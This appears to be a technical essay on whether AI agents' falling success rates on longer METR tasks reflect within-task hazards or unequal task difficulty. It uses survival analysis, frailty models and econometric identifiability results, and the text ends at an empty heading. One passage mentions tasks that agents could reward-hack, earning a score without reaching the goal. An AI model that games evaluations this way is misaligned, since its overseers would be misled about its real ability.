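Gamma frailty reproduces METR's formula exactly only when β is 1. Zhao shows that constant-hazard tasks can still produce the curve when β is below 1, but their frailties must follow a different distribution. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazards and very unequal difficulty, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape parameter κ was 0.53, although the shape within each task was 1.

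### How agent data differ from a cohort

The explanation that hard cases drop out fits a group of patients better than it fits METR's data. Patients who die early are missing from the group at later ages, but METR does not remove the tasks that the agent fails. If half the tasks are hard at every length, the agent attempts the same share of hard tasks at four hours as at one hour, but it fails nearly all the hard four-hour tasks.

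The pooled hazard falls anyway, because it depends only on the average success rate at each length. In the two-class example, dividing the 34% success rate on two-hour tasks by the 48% rate on one-hour tasks gives 72%, the same as in the imagined cohort. Treating that 72% as a real run's chance of surviving its second hour requires the prefix assumption, but the decline in the pooled hazard follows from averaging alone.

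Proschan could separate the two explanations because each aircraft's air conditioning failed many times, which gave him a distribution of failure times for each aircraft. Running a METR task many times gives only a success rate at one length. A 45% success rate on a four-hour task fits a constant hazard of 0.2 per hour, but it also fits a hazard concentrated in the first or last hour.

A cohort and a task suite also differ in how their mix of cases arises. A cohort has the same members at every age, apart from those who have died, so their initial frailties are fixed. In a task suite, the mix at each length depends on which tasks the designers happened to include. To use the frailty model, Zhao therefore has to assume that difficulty has the same distribution at every length.

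If this assumption is wrong, the pooled curve can become flatter or steeper for reasons unrelated to the hazard within any task. Suppose half of the one-hour tasks are still easy, but 60% of the four-hour tasks are easy. Success at four hours would then be 27% instead of 22%, and the pooled hazard would seem to fall even faster. If only 40% of the four-hour tasks were easy, success would be 18%.

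## Which differences between tasks flatten the curve, and how large are they?

Differences between tasks keep the pooled hazard falling, and so flatten the pooled curve, only if an agent finds some tasks harder than others from start to finish. Occasional hard steps in every task also leave some tasks harder overall, but they don't have this lasting effect.

### Lasting and passing difficulty

Suppose a task is a chain of n steps, as in Ord's model. Nine in ten steps always succeed, and one in ten succeeds half the time, so the average chance of passing a step is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The success rate over n steps depends on how the uncertain steps are distributed across tasks.

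If each step has a 10% chance of being a coin flip, whatever the other steps are like, the average success rate is

E[p₁p₂…pₙ] = E[p₁] · E[p₂] · … · E[pₙ] = 0.95ⁿ

because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. This curve is exponential, with a constant risk of 5% per step, however uneven the steps are. The tasks still differ. Among ten-step tasks, 35% contain no coin flips and the agent always passes them, 39% contain one, and 26% contain two or more. The average over all of them is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%.

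Now suppose the difficulty belongs to the task, so that nine tasks in ten consist entirely of steps that always succeed and one in ten consists entirely of coin flips. The average success rate over n steps is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ. For any n above 1, this is higher than 0.95ⁿ, the rate under a constant 5% risk per step. The risk per step starts at 5% and drops almost to zero as the runs on coin-flip tasks fail. In general, if the chance p of completing a step varies between tasks, the average of pⁿ exceeds the nth power of the average p for any n above 1.

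| Steps | Each step drawn afresh | Difficulty lasts five steps | Difficulty lasts the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 67% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 36% | 90% |

In the middle column, the difficulty changes every five steps, as it might when an agent moves from one file to the next. The agent fails in about 10% of the remaining runs in each block, so the curve is exponential again from block to block. Difficulty that lasts for only part of a task therefore bends the beginning of the curve and lowers the overall risk, but doesn't keep flattening the curve at long lengths.

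Real tasks probably combine both kinds of variation. If coin flips make up 5% of the steps in half the tasks and 15% in the other half, the average step still succeeds 95% of the time. But 15% of 50-step tasks succeed, compared with 8% if every task had the same share of coin flips.

Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, applied a chain of this kind to METR's data. The chance of success is the product of the chances of doing each step well enough, given that the earlier steps went well. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, which serves as the cumulative hazard. Ududec let this sum grow as a power of task length and added effects for models and tasks.

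Ududec tried a new statistical model because METR's logistic fit leaves patterns in its errors. Some groups of AI models all do better than the fit predicts or all do worse, and the same is true of results on some groups of tasks. The new model removed the pattern among the AI models but not the one among the tasks. The remaining pattern would be expected if some kinds of task are hard for today's agents throughout, though Ududec does not know the cause and thinks it might just be the choice of tasks in the suite.

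### How far do tasks of the same length differ?

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) give the most detailed estimate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They used item-response theory, a branch of statistics developed for exams, to reanalyse METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Jonas Moss had fitted a model of this type to METR's data earlier in 2026.

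In their fuller model, the chance p that system j passes task i in one run follows

log(p / (1 − p)) = αⱼ − βθᵢ

where αⱼ is the system's ability and θᵢ is the task's latent difficulty. The difficulty has three parts: a function f of the logarithm of human time, an offset for the task's family, and an offset for the task itself. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can rise at any rate but can't fall. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line and has no offsets.

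Nguyen and Fithian found that f is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is about as hard for an AI system as a 2-minute one. They conclude that raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

If the thirty-minute task has the same chance of success as the two-minute one, its average hazard per minute is only a fifteenth as high. The pooled hazard is therefore close to zero along the flat stretch, and it rises again when success starts to fall after 30 minutes. Neither a Weibull nor a log-logistic curve can fit a hazard that falls and then rises. Overhead may be one cause of the flat stretch, since Kwa and colleagues saw people spend much of the time a 5-to-15-minute task took them reading instructions and working out how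 to submit.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the spline by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both their models did better than a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gains were largest for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the fitted curves almost coincide, so the flat stretch probably explains little of the low κ of recent agents.

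For those agents, the spread of difficulty among tasks of the same length matters more. Nguyen and Fithian compared f with a line on which human time would explain half of the variance in difficulty. By this standard, human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite, but poorly among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. *BRIDGE* (2026) also estimated latent difficulties for METR's tasks, and a straight-line fit between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variance (R² = 0.81).

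An R² of 0.81 still leaves room for large errors, because METR's tasks range from about one second to 30 hours. If their human times were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the unexplained 19% of the variance would correspond to a typical error of a factor of four. A one-hour task could easily be as hard as an average fifteen-minute or four-hour task.

R² also depends on the range of task lengths. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a reader removed the very short SWAA tasks, and the R² between human time and average success fell from 0.83 to 0.51. The drop in success with each doubling of length hardly changed, going from 7.2 to 7.6 percentage points. A commenter who co-wrote METR's original paper replied that a shorter range always lowers R², and that a suite of only 47-minute tasks would have an R² of zero. The R² of 0.51 therefore shows how much variation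 remains among the longer tasks, but the fall from 0.83 does not mean that they are more unequal.

### Why agreement between runs is a sign of unequal tasks

Nguyen and Fithian found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, the attempts either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if runs were independent and each had the success chance that the fitted curve gives for the task's length.

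If a task has a success chance of p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed or all fail is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. If every task of a certain length has a 50% chance, all six of six runs agree only 3% of the time. If half of the tasks have a 90% chance and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but all six runs agree 53% of the time. With chances of 99% and 1%, they agree 94% of the time. Runs that agree more often than they would if every task had the average success rate therefore suggest that the tasks have different chances of success.

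The expected figure is as high as 60% because most tasks are far from an agent's horizon. Nearly all runs pass on very short tasks and nearly all fail on very long ones, whether or not the tasks differ. Runs should disagree on tasks near the horizon, but GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours were unanimous about two-thirds of the time.

Some differences between tasks are specific to one agent. An agent may always solve a task that another agent of equal ability always fails, perhaps because the first agent's training included similar problems. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this with a correlation between runs of the same agent on the same task. In a single agent's success curve, these differences and the ones shared by all agents both act as frailty. Runs might also have the same result because of something outside the task, such as a fault in the testing software.

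When all runs of a task agree, that does not show that differences between tasks flatten the curve, because hard steps scattered independently through tasks also make runs agree. Suppose that each minute of work independently has a 1% chance of containing an obstacle that the agent can never overcome. The agent then solves a given task on every run or on none, but the success rate pooled across tasks still falls exactly exponentially with task length.

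### Errors in human times

The way the benchmark was built can also flatten the pooled curve. The table starts with an imaginary agent that has a half-life of one hour and the same constant hazard on every task, then adds one distortion at a time. The last column gives the shape parameter of the Weibull curve that passes through the success rates at 15 minutes and 4 hours.

| Distortion | Success at 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours | Apparent κ |
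|---|---|---|
| None | 84%, 50%, 6% | 1.00 |
| Human times as inaccurate as METR's estimates | 78%, 48%, 16% | 0.72 |
| Hazard 24% lower with each doubling of task length | 74%, 50%, 20% | 0.60 |
| 10% of tasks impossible at every length | 76%, 45%, 6% | 0.84 |
| 10% of tasks always passed at every length | 86%, 55%, 16% | 0.90 |

An error in a task's recorded human time has the same effect as frailty. If a task recorded as one hour actually takes two, an agent with a constant hazard faces twice the cumulative hazard expected from the recorded time, as it would on a true one-hour task with a frailty of 2. Because of such errors, tasks with the same recorded length differ in true length.

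These errors are large. METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks and found that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is four. Averaging four successful attempts should bring 80% of the recorded times within a factor of about 1.6. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task but lacked valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

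An error as large as the one in METR's estimates of human times is equivalent to a frailty variance of about 2. The error in a single timing is equivalent to about 0.8, and the error in the average of four timings to about 0.16. If every task had four successful timings, errors would raise the imaginary agent's success rate at four hours only from 6% to 8%. The flattening from errors should therefore come mostly from the longest tasks, where most human times are estimates.

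Some of the time estimates look implausible even without a statistical model. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data list the easy version of a task the contributor wrote at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

METR tried to correct for these errors by adding more noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. By METR's formula, the slope β rises from about 0.6 to 0.77. If the correction is right, errors in human times explain a substantial part of the flatness of this model's curve, but not all of it. The correction is very uncertain, though. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same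 and sometimes more than doubled.

Errors that affect all tasks equally do not change the shape of the curve. For example, METR says that averaging human times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25% longer, which would shift the whole curve to the right.

Other errors vary with task length. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, as the highest values in noisy data usually are, and this flattens the far end of the curve. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and says that including them would have increased the measured lengths. If people fail more often on long tasks, leaving out these attempts understates the lengths of long tasks the most and makes the curve steeper.

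### Which tasks are at which length

The second version of METR's suite has 66 SWAA tasks, 157 HCAST tasks and five RE-Bench tasks, and the three groups cover different lengths. As in the two-class example, an agent's curve is flatter if the longest tasks happen to suit it and steeper if they don't.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed four RE-Bench tasks in 86% to 100% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.5 had passed each of them in at most half. When METR removed the 34 tasks with public descriptions, which include all of RE-Bench, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Its 80% horizon also fell, so the slope of its success curve rose only slightly, from about 0.6 to 0.65.

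Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve instead became steeper, because the model failed the only six tasks between two and four hours long in the first version of the suite. *How to game the METR plot* says that most of these tasks were cybersecurity contests, and its writer suspects that the model failed all six because Anthropic was cautious about training dangerous hacking skills.

Replacing part of the suite also changed the slopes of individual agents. Zhao fitted both versions, and four of the strongest agents appear in each:

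| Agent | Slope β, first version | Slope β, second version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| o3 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.88 | 0.87 |

All four curves are flatter in the second version, although the models are the same. METR also changed its testing software but found that this had a relatively small effect. It believes the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Errors in human times may also have contributed, since 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the second version lack measured human times, compared with 8 of 14 in the first. Zhao gives no margins of error for these slopes, so the smaller changes could be noise. But a drop as large as GPT-5's suggests the slope depends on the tasks as well as the agent.

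Longer tasks may also be systematically easier or harder per minute. If the hazard is constant within each task but falls by 24% each time task length doubles, the pooled curve is a Weibull with a κ of 0.6. A κ as low as Hamilton's can therefore arise even if the hazard never falls within a task and all tasks of the same length have the same hazard.

Benchmark designers could create this pattern unintentionally. METR says that, like most developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. It acknowledges that this is a possible selection bias. A 20-hour task chosen this way may be easier per hour than most 20-hour jobs. Automatic scoring may have a similar effect if it excludes the long jobs with the vaguest goals.

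Longer tasks can also be harder per minute, which makes the curve steeper. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found a much steeper slope on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on METR's own tasks. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's hard problems are harder for reasons besides length.

Messiness, meaning how many of the complications of real work a task has, is one visible source of unequal difficulty. Transformer's critical essay *Against the METR graph* points out that no model passed more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks in METR's original results. A mixture of messy and tidy tasks at every length flattens the curve, but the curve gets steeper if messy tasks tend to be long.

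### Broken tasks and undeserved passes

A task with confusing instructions or a faulty scoring program may be impossible to pass. If a share q of the tasks at every length are impossible, every success rate is multiplied by 1 − q, which flattens the left end of the curve as misread instructions do.

Failures on easy tasks strongly affect METR's fit because the regression penalises each result by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% incurs a penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty when the predicted rate is 50%. The fitted slope is shallower because that reduces these penalties.

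Some tasks have the opposite fault, because an agent can pass them without doing the work. These tasks keep the success rate from falling to zero at long lengths. If 10% of eight-hour tasks were like this, the imaginary agent's success rate at that length would be about 10% instead of 0.4%.

When METR revised its suite, it removed or redefined about a third of the original tasks, generally because they had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to reward-hack, meaning that an agent could earn the score without achieving the goal. Many of these flaws may have been minor. METR also reviews suspicious runs and corrects their scores, which should remove many undeserved passes.

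Broken tasks should matter more as agents improve. When an agent passes nearly every sound task, most of its remaining failures are on broken ones, which may be of any length. METR found that on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, success was strongly related to the time humans needed for GPT-4 Turbo, but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR listed errors in the questions' official answers as one possible explanation for such weak relationships, which would need testing.

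### Where human time barely predicts success

In some kinds of work, longer tasks are only slightly harder. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of 41 language models' answers to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work task. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. The average success rate was 60%, and it fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks took people ten times as long. In about half the job families, such as management or legal work, the researchers could not distinguish the slope from zero.

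The odds of failure in these data rise by about 8% with each doubling of the time a human takes, compared with about 80% on METR's software tasks. When METR compared benchmarks across domains, it treated time horizons as meaningless if the rise was below 28% for more than half of the models.

If the results of Mertens and colleagues are read as a survival curve, they would mean that models run a high risk of failing in the first minutes of a task and almost none afterwards. A more natural explanation is that the difficulty of a work task depends mostly on things other than its length. The curve became slightly flatter when the researchers controlled for occupation and other factors, so the mixture of occupations does not explain its flatness. Errors in the task times, which the workers reported themselves, would also flatten the curve. The models also gave single written answers instead of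 working through a task as agents.

Video questions show a similar pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes long and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. To check whether irrelevant footage was masking a stronger relationship between length and success, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with labels for the relevant parts of each video. Success fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the margin of error included zero.

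METR's explanation is that a question about a long video does not need many more steps than one about a short video. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a task takes a person, since people can skip through a video. In SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job should be a reasonable guide to the hours it takes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to price. METR has no explanation for this result, even though the jobs resemble its own software tasks.

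## Can the success curve alone show which explanation is right?

The success curve alone can't show which explanation is right if it is a log-logistic with a slope β of 1 or less, or a Weibull with a shape κ of 1 or less. Zhao proved that any such curve can be an average of exponential curves, so every task could have a constant hazard.

The second result also covers hazards that change within a task. Suppose each task has the cumulative hazard Z(t/s)^k, where k is the within-task shape and Z is the task's frailty, which has the same distribution at every length. Such tasks can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ only if k is at least κ.

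A fitted κ of 0.6 therefore shows only that k is 0.6 or more, because mixing easy and hard tasks can pull the pooled hazard down over time but can't push it up. Within a task, the hazard could fall as fast as k = 0.6 implies, fall more slowly, stay constant or rise.

### Why constant hazards are enough

The first result depends on a property called complete monotonicity, which means that a curve's derivatives alternate in sign. The curve falls, the fall slows down, the slowing itself slows down, and so on. An exponential success curve has this property, and so does any average of such curves, because averaging numbers that share a sign can't change the sign. Bernstein's theorem gives the converse, that every completely monotone curve that starts at 1 is an average of exponential curves.

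Zhao therefore only has to show that METR's curve has this pattern of signs. The function 1/(1 + u) has it, and replacing u with (t/h)^β preserves it if β is 1 or less, because the slope of (t/h)^β then has the same pattern. If β is above 1, the pooled hazard rises at first. The pooled hazard of a mixture of constant hazards never rises, so no such mixture gives that curve.

For the second result, Zhao chooses k first, then works out which distribution of frailties would give the curve. The frailties follow a Mittag-Leffler distribution with index β/k for a log-logistic curve, and a positive stable distribution with index κ/k for a Weibull curve. Neither distribution exists for an index above 1, so k can't be below β or κ. With an index of 1, the Mittag-Leffler distribution is an exponential distribution. A lower index means more very easy tasks and more very hard ones.

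The value of k cannot be lower than β. For very short tasks of length t, the chance of failing any one task is proportional to t^k, while the average chance across all tasks of that length is proportional to t^β. If k were below β, then at short enough lengths every task's chance of failure would be above the average, which is impossible.

### One curve from three kinds of task

Zhao's example is a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. A within-task shape of 0.8, 1 or 2 can produce this same curve, each when paired with its own distribution of frailties. The table shows what each combination implies about individual tasks for an agent with a one-hour horizon. The last column relies on the prefix assumption and describes a task where the agent has a 50% chance of getting through the first hour.

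| Within-task shape k | Hazard when time into the task doubles | One-hour tasks with a success chance above 90% | One-hour tasks with a success chance below 10% | Chance of getting through the second hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls by 13% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | Stays the same | 16% | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | Doubles | 33% | 36% | 13% |

The pooled success rate is the same in all three rows at every length, but a supervisor would want to relax after the first hour if k were 0.8 and watch much more closely if k were 2. An analyst who treated the pooled curve as the curve for a single task would put the chance of getting through the second hour at 73%, higher than in any row. That figure would be right for each task only if all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

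More data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. With ten times as many tasks, METR could measure the curve more precisely and perhaps settle whether a Weibull or a log-logistic fits better. But all three versions predict the same success rate at each length, so they would fit the larger data set equally well, even if it included longer tasks.

### The quarter rule

The ratio of METR's published 80% horizon to its 50% horizon shows whether β is above 1. By METR's formula, this ratio is 4^(−1/β), which is one quarter when β is 1 and increases with β. Constant hazards can therefore account for the fitted curve if and only if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

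Most agents meet this condition. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope between 0.77 and 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on the boundary, while Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. In the second version of METR's suite, Gemini 3 Pro is the only model for which Zhao estimates a slope above 1, at 1.01.

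A slope clearly above 1 would be more informative. The pooled hazard would then rise at first, and since mixing tasks can't cause a rise, the hazard would have to rise within at least some tasks. In the Weibull model, such a slope means that k is above 1. Zhao also shows, without assuming the Weibull form, that a slope above 1 rules out a shared within-task hazard that never rises. The slopes for o3 and GPT-5 were slightly above 1 in the first version of the suite but below 1 in the second.

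This inference also depends on the log-logistic being the right curve. If every task had the same constant hazard, the true curve would be exponential and the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be 0.32. A log-logistic curve through those two points has a slope of 1.22. An analyst who trusted the formula would conclude that the hazard rises within tasks, although it is constant.

### What the results assume

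Zhao's second result requires difficulty to have the same distribution at every length. Without this assumption, the curve is even less informative. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but the hazard is 23% higher with each doubling of task length. The pooled curve is then a Weibull with a κ of 1.3, which looks as if the hazard rises within tasks. The curve also no longer sets a lower limit on k. If k were 0.5 and longer tasks were harder by the same 23% per doubling, κ would be 0.8, so the hazard within a task would fall faster than the pooled hazard.

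The model also assumes proportional hazards, which means that the risk of failure follows the same course in every task and frailty only scales it up or down. Real tasks may not fit this assumption. An agent might be most likely to fail a debugging task at the start, when it has to find the fault, and a data-conversion task at the end, when it has to produce the right format. In economics, Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) tested the proportional hazards assumption on employment and price-change data with two observations for each individual or product, and rejected it.

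If the hazards aren't proportional, the first result still holds, because it only requires that some set of constant hazards could produce the curve. The second result holds only for the average within-task hazard, weighted by success as before. That average can't fall faster than the pooled hazard, but the hazard within a particular task can.

Without the prefix assumption, k describes how quickly failure becomes more likely as length increases across tasks of the same frailty, so a k of 1 would not imply that an agent's risk stays constant during a run. None of these doubts strengthens the case for a falling hazard, because dropping an assumption allows more explanations without ruling any out.

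### Are such large differences between tasks plausible?

For a log-logistic curve, any k above β requires frailties with an infinite mean, because METR's formula gives an infinite hazard at time zero when β is below 1. If all the within-task hazards are constant, their average must also be infinite. This may seem like a good reason to reject constant hazards, since no real agent fails infinitely fast.

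But the infinite mean frailty comes from a tiny share of tasks. In the version with k = 1 and a one-hour horizon, capping the hazard at 10 per minute, a rate at which half of all runs would fail within about four seconds, lowers the hazard of only 0.13% of tasks. The cap makes the mean frailty finite but changes the success rate by at most 0.13 percentage points at any length, a difference METR could not detect with a few hundred tasks. With k = 2, a cap at the same four-second half-life affects about 0.35% of tasks.

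The spread among the other tasks is less extreme than it sounds. With k = 2, the agent almost always passes a third of the tasks at its horizon and almost always fails another third. GPT-5's results near its horizon were about this uneven.

An exact match to METR's formula requires task difficulty to follow a Mittag-Leffler distribution, which might also seem an odd coincidence. But the data don't determine the curve that precisely, so the match needn't be exact. For example, gamma frailty with a variance of 2, which has a finite mean, gives success rates within three percentage points of Zhao's example curve at all lengths from 15 minutes to four hours.

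Simplicity, measured by the number of parameters, doesn't settle the question either. Ord moved from the constant hazard, the simplest model in survival analysis, to the Weibull, the standard second-simplest, because every agent's κ was significantly below 1. The Weibull's falling hazard takes two parameters, but a mixture of constant hazards with gamma frailty also takes two, a rate and a variance.

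The mixture's one advantage is that analysts already know that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, whereas a hazard that falls within tasks would be an additional cause. This is a good reason not to infer a falling hazard from the curve, but a weaker reason to believe that the hazard is constant. There may be too little frailty to explain the whole decline, and nothing about METR's tasks makes a k of exactly 1 more likely than 0.9 or 1.2.

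### True and spurious duration dependence

Labour economists have the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work longer are less likely to find a job in the next week. Long unemployment may itself reduce their chances, for example because employers distrust long gaps. Or the people with the best prospects may find jobs first, leaving those whose chances were always poor. Economists call the first explanation true duration dependence and the second spurious duration dependence.

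Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that nobody could tell the two explanations apart in a proportional hazard model. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that researchers can if the hazard also depends on characteristics they observe.

In the two-class example, the hazards are 2 and 0.2 per hour. Suppose poor documentation doubles the hazard on every task. At the start, the pooled hazard is 2.2 per hour on poorly documented tasks, twice the 1.1 on the others. At one hour it is 0.50 compared with 0.46, only 9% higher, because hard tasks make up an even smaller share of the successes when documentation is poor. The shrinking gap is a sign of frailty, since the pooled hazard would still be twice as high if all tasks were otherwise alike.

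The method requires the characteristic to multiply the hazard by the same factor throughout the task and to be unrelated to the hidden differences. Messiness would fail the second condition if messy tasks were also harder in unrecorded ways. Elbers and Ridder's proof also requires frailty to have a finite mean. METR's curve is log-logistic, and doubling every hazard moves such a curve to the left without changing its slope, whatever the value of k. The analyst therefore could not learn anything about k from the observed characteristic without first ruling out frailty with an infinite mean.

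*The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model* (Heckman and Singer, 1984) gives other conditions, including some for models without observed characteristics. Heckman and Taber explain these alternatives in their survey, *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*. Researchers can allow frailty to have an infinite mean if they specify in advance how thick the tail of its distribution is. Or they can assume that the within-task hazard is Weibull and that frailty has a finite mean, and then recover k from the survival curve alone.

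The survey also includes a theorem that resembles Zhao's second result. If one combination of hazard and frailty fits the data, raising the cumulative hazard to any power above 1 gives another that fits equally well, with a different frailty distribution. The effects of the observed characteristics are raised to the same power. Heckman and Taber add that any model with a falling Weibull hazard and finite-mean frailty has an exact equivalent with a constant hazard and infinite-mean frailty.

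Ridder and Woutersen (2003), in *The Singularity of the Information Matrix of the Mixed Proportional Hazard Model*, proposed replacing the finite-mean condition with a requirement that the underlying hazard be neither zero nor infinite at the start. They searched the empirical literature and judged that this holds in most studies, but not all.

The two conditions lead to different conclusions for METR's curve. If frailty has a finite mean, k must equal β, so the hazard falls within tasks whenever β is below 1. But a Weibull hazard starts at infinity if k is below 1 and at zero if k is above 1. Ridder and Woutersen's condition rules out both, so k must be 1 and the hazard is constant within tasks. Both conditions are reasonable, and both concern the first instants of a task. METR's only evidence about such short times comes from the SWAA tasks, whose content is quite different from that of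 the longer tasks.

Even when a condition makes the answer unique in theory, researchers may need very large samples to find it. *The Informativeness of Estimation Moments* (2019) describes it as well known that unobserved differences are "poorly distinguished from duration dependence". Ridder and Woutersen report that if researchers assume only a finite mean, the error in their estimates may shrink no faster than the logarithm of the sample size grows. At that rate, going from 1,000 tasks to a million would only halve the error, and METR's suite has 228 tasks.

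Exit rates from unemployment don't separate the two explanations on their own, so economists have looked for other kinds of data. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) uses differences in how much notice workers received before a layoff.

Repeated spells are especially useful. Honoré (1993), in *Identification Results for Duration Models with Multiple Spells*, proved that researchers who observe at least two spells for each person need no condition on the mean or the tail of frailty. Someone who has one long spell of unemployment because of a low hazard will tend to have another, so researchers can use the link between each person's spells to infer how much people differ. Heckman and Taber note that this works even without observed characteristics.

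Running an agent twice on the same task is similar but less informative. Each spell of unemployment has its own recorded length, but a second run of a METR task adds only another pass or fail at the same human time.

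## What do repeated runs of the same task reveal?

Running the same task twice helps show whether an agent's failures come from chance or from differences between tasks of the same length. If an agent passes half the time at some length, both runs will succeed on about 25% of tasks if each run has an independent 50% chance of success, but on 50% if the agent always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest.

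*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proposes a simple test for such hidden differences between tasks. It measures the gap between how often several runs of a task all succeed and how often they would if every task had the average success chance. This gap doesn't show how the hazard changes during a task, but Zhao found that you can learn about that by comparing how often two runs both succeed with how often single runs succeed on longer tasks.

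### The two-run identity

In the frailty model, the agent passes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the task's frailty and k is the within-task shape. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of this:

[exp(−Z(t/s)^k)]² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) · t/s)^k)

The last expression is the chance that a single run passes a task with the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. The model assumes that frailty has the same distribution at every length, so averaging over tasks gives Zhao's identity for the two-run curve, the probability at each human time that two runs of the same task both succeed:

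two-run success at length t = S(2^(1/k) · t)

The cumulative hazard over two runs of a task is twice that of one run. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length also doubles the cumulative hazard of a single run. If the hazard rises during a run, the cumulative hazard doubles before the length does, so the two-run curve is closer to the single-run curve along the length axis than it would be with a constant hazard. If the hazard falls, the curves are further apart.

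In the two-class example, the hazards are constant, so k is 1. On one-hour tasks, two runs both succeed on 1.8% of the hard tasks and 67% of the easy ones, or 34% overall. A single run on two-hour tasks also succeeds 34% of the time. The two rates would match for any mix of hard and easy tasks, because the mix affects both in the same way.

The identity distinguishes between the three explanations that Zhao's example curve could not separate. At any given task length, all the rows below have the same single-run success rate, for an agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope β of 0.8.

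| Within-task shape k | One run succeeds at one hour | Two runs both succeed at one hour | Length at which one run succeeds as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| 1 | 50% | 36% | 2 hours |
| 2 | 50% | 43% | 1 hour 25 minutes |

GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never passed another third. If the remaining tasks were coin flips, two runs would both succeed on 42% of all these tasks. In the frailty model, the two-run success rate at the horizon is 1/(1 + 2^(β/k)). With GPT-5's first-release slope of β = 1.11, a rate of 42% gives a rough estimate for k of 2.3, while a constant hazard (k = 1) would give a rate of only 32%.

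One alternative model that METR tried allows for a correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same task. At the horizon, two runs would then both succeed 27.5% of the time, well below the rough figure for GPT-5.

### Estimating the shape from passes and fails

Zhao estimates two-run success on a task as the share of pairs of runs in which both passed. If an agent passes four of six runs, it passes both runs in 6 of the 15 possible pairs, or 40%. Squaring the observed success rate of 67% would give 44%. Squaring overestimates two-run success on average because chance variation in the observed rate inflates its square.

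Zhao first fits METR's logistic curve to the single-run results, then slides it left without changing its slope until its average height over the tasks matches the average two-run success rate. This shift, measured in doublings of human time, is the estimate of 1/k. A shift of one doubling means a constant hazard, and a smaller shift means a rising hazard.

A weaker result holds without the Weibull form. The cumulative hazard can follow any increasing curve H(t), as long as tasks differ only by a frailty multiplier on that curve. Two-run success at length t then equals single-run success at the length where the curve reaches 2H(t). If the average hazard per minute, H(t)/t, never rises, doubling the length at most doubles H, so the two success curves are at least one doubling of length apart.

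A shorter distance rules out both a constant hazard and one that only falls. It doesn't show that the hazard rises throughout, because the distance could be shorter at some lengths and longer at others. An estimate above one doubling also wouldn't prove that the hazard falls. Zhao's estimator combines all lengths into one distance, and the bound applies to that distance only if the pooled curve is log-logistic.

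This result holds whether or not frailty has a finite mean, whereas with only single runs the answer depended on that condition. Zhao also shows that if the curves were known exactly, adding the three-run curve would determine the full shape of the shared hazard, but not its overall level.

### What METR's runs show

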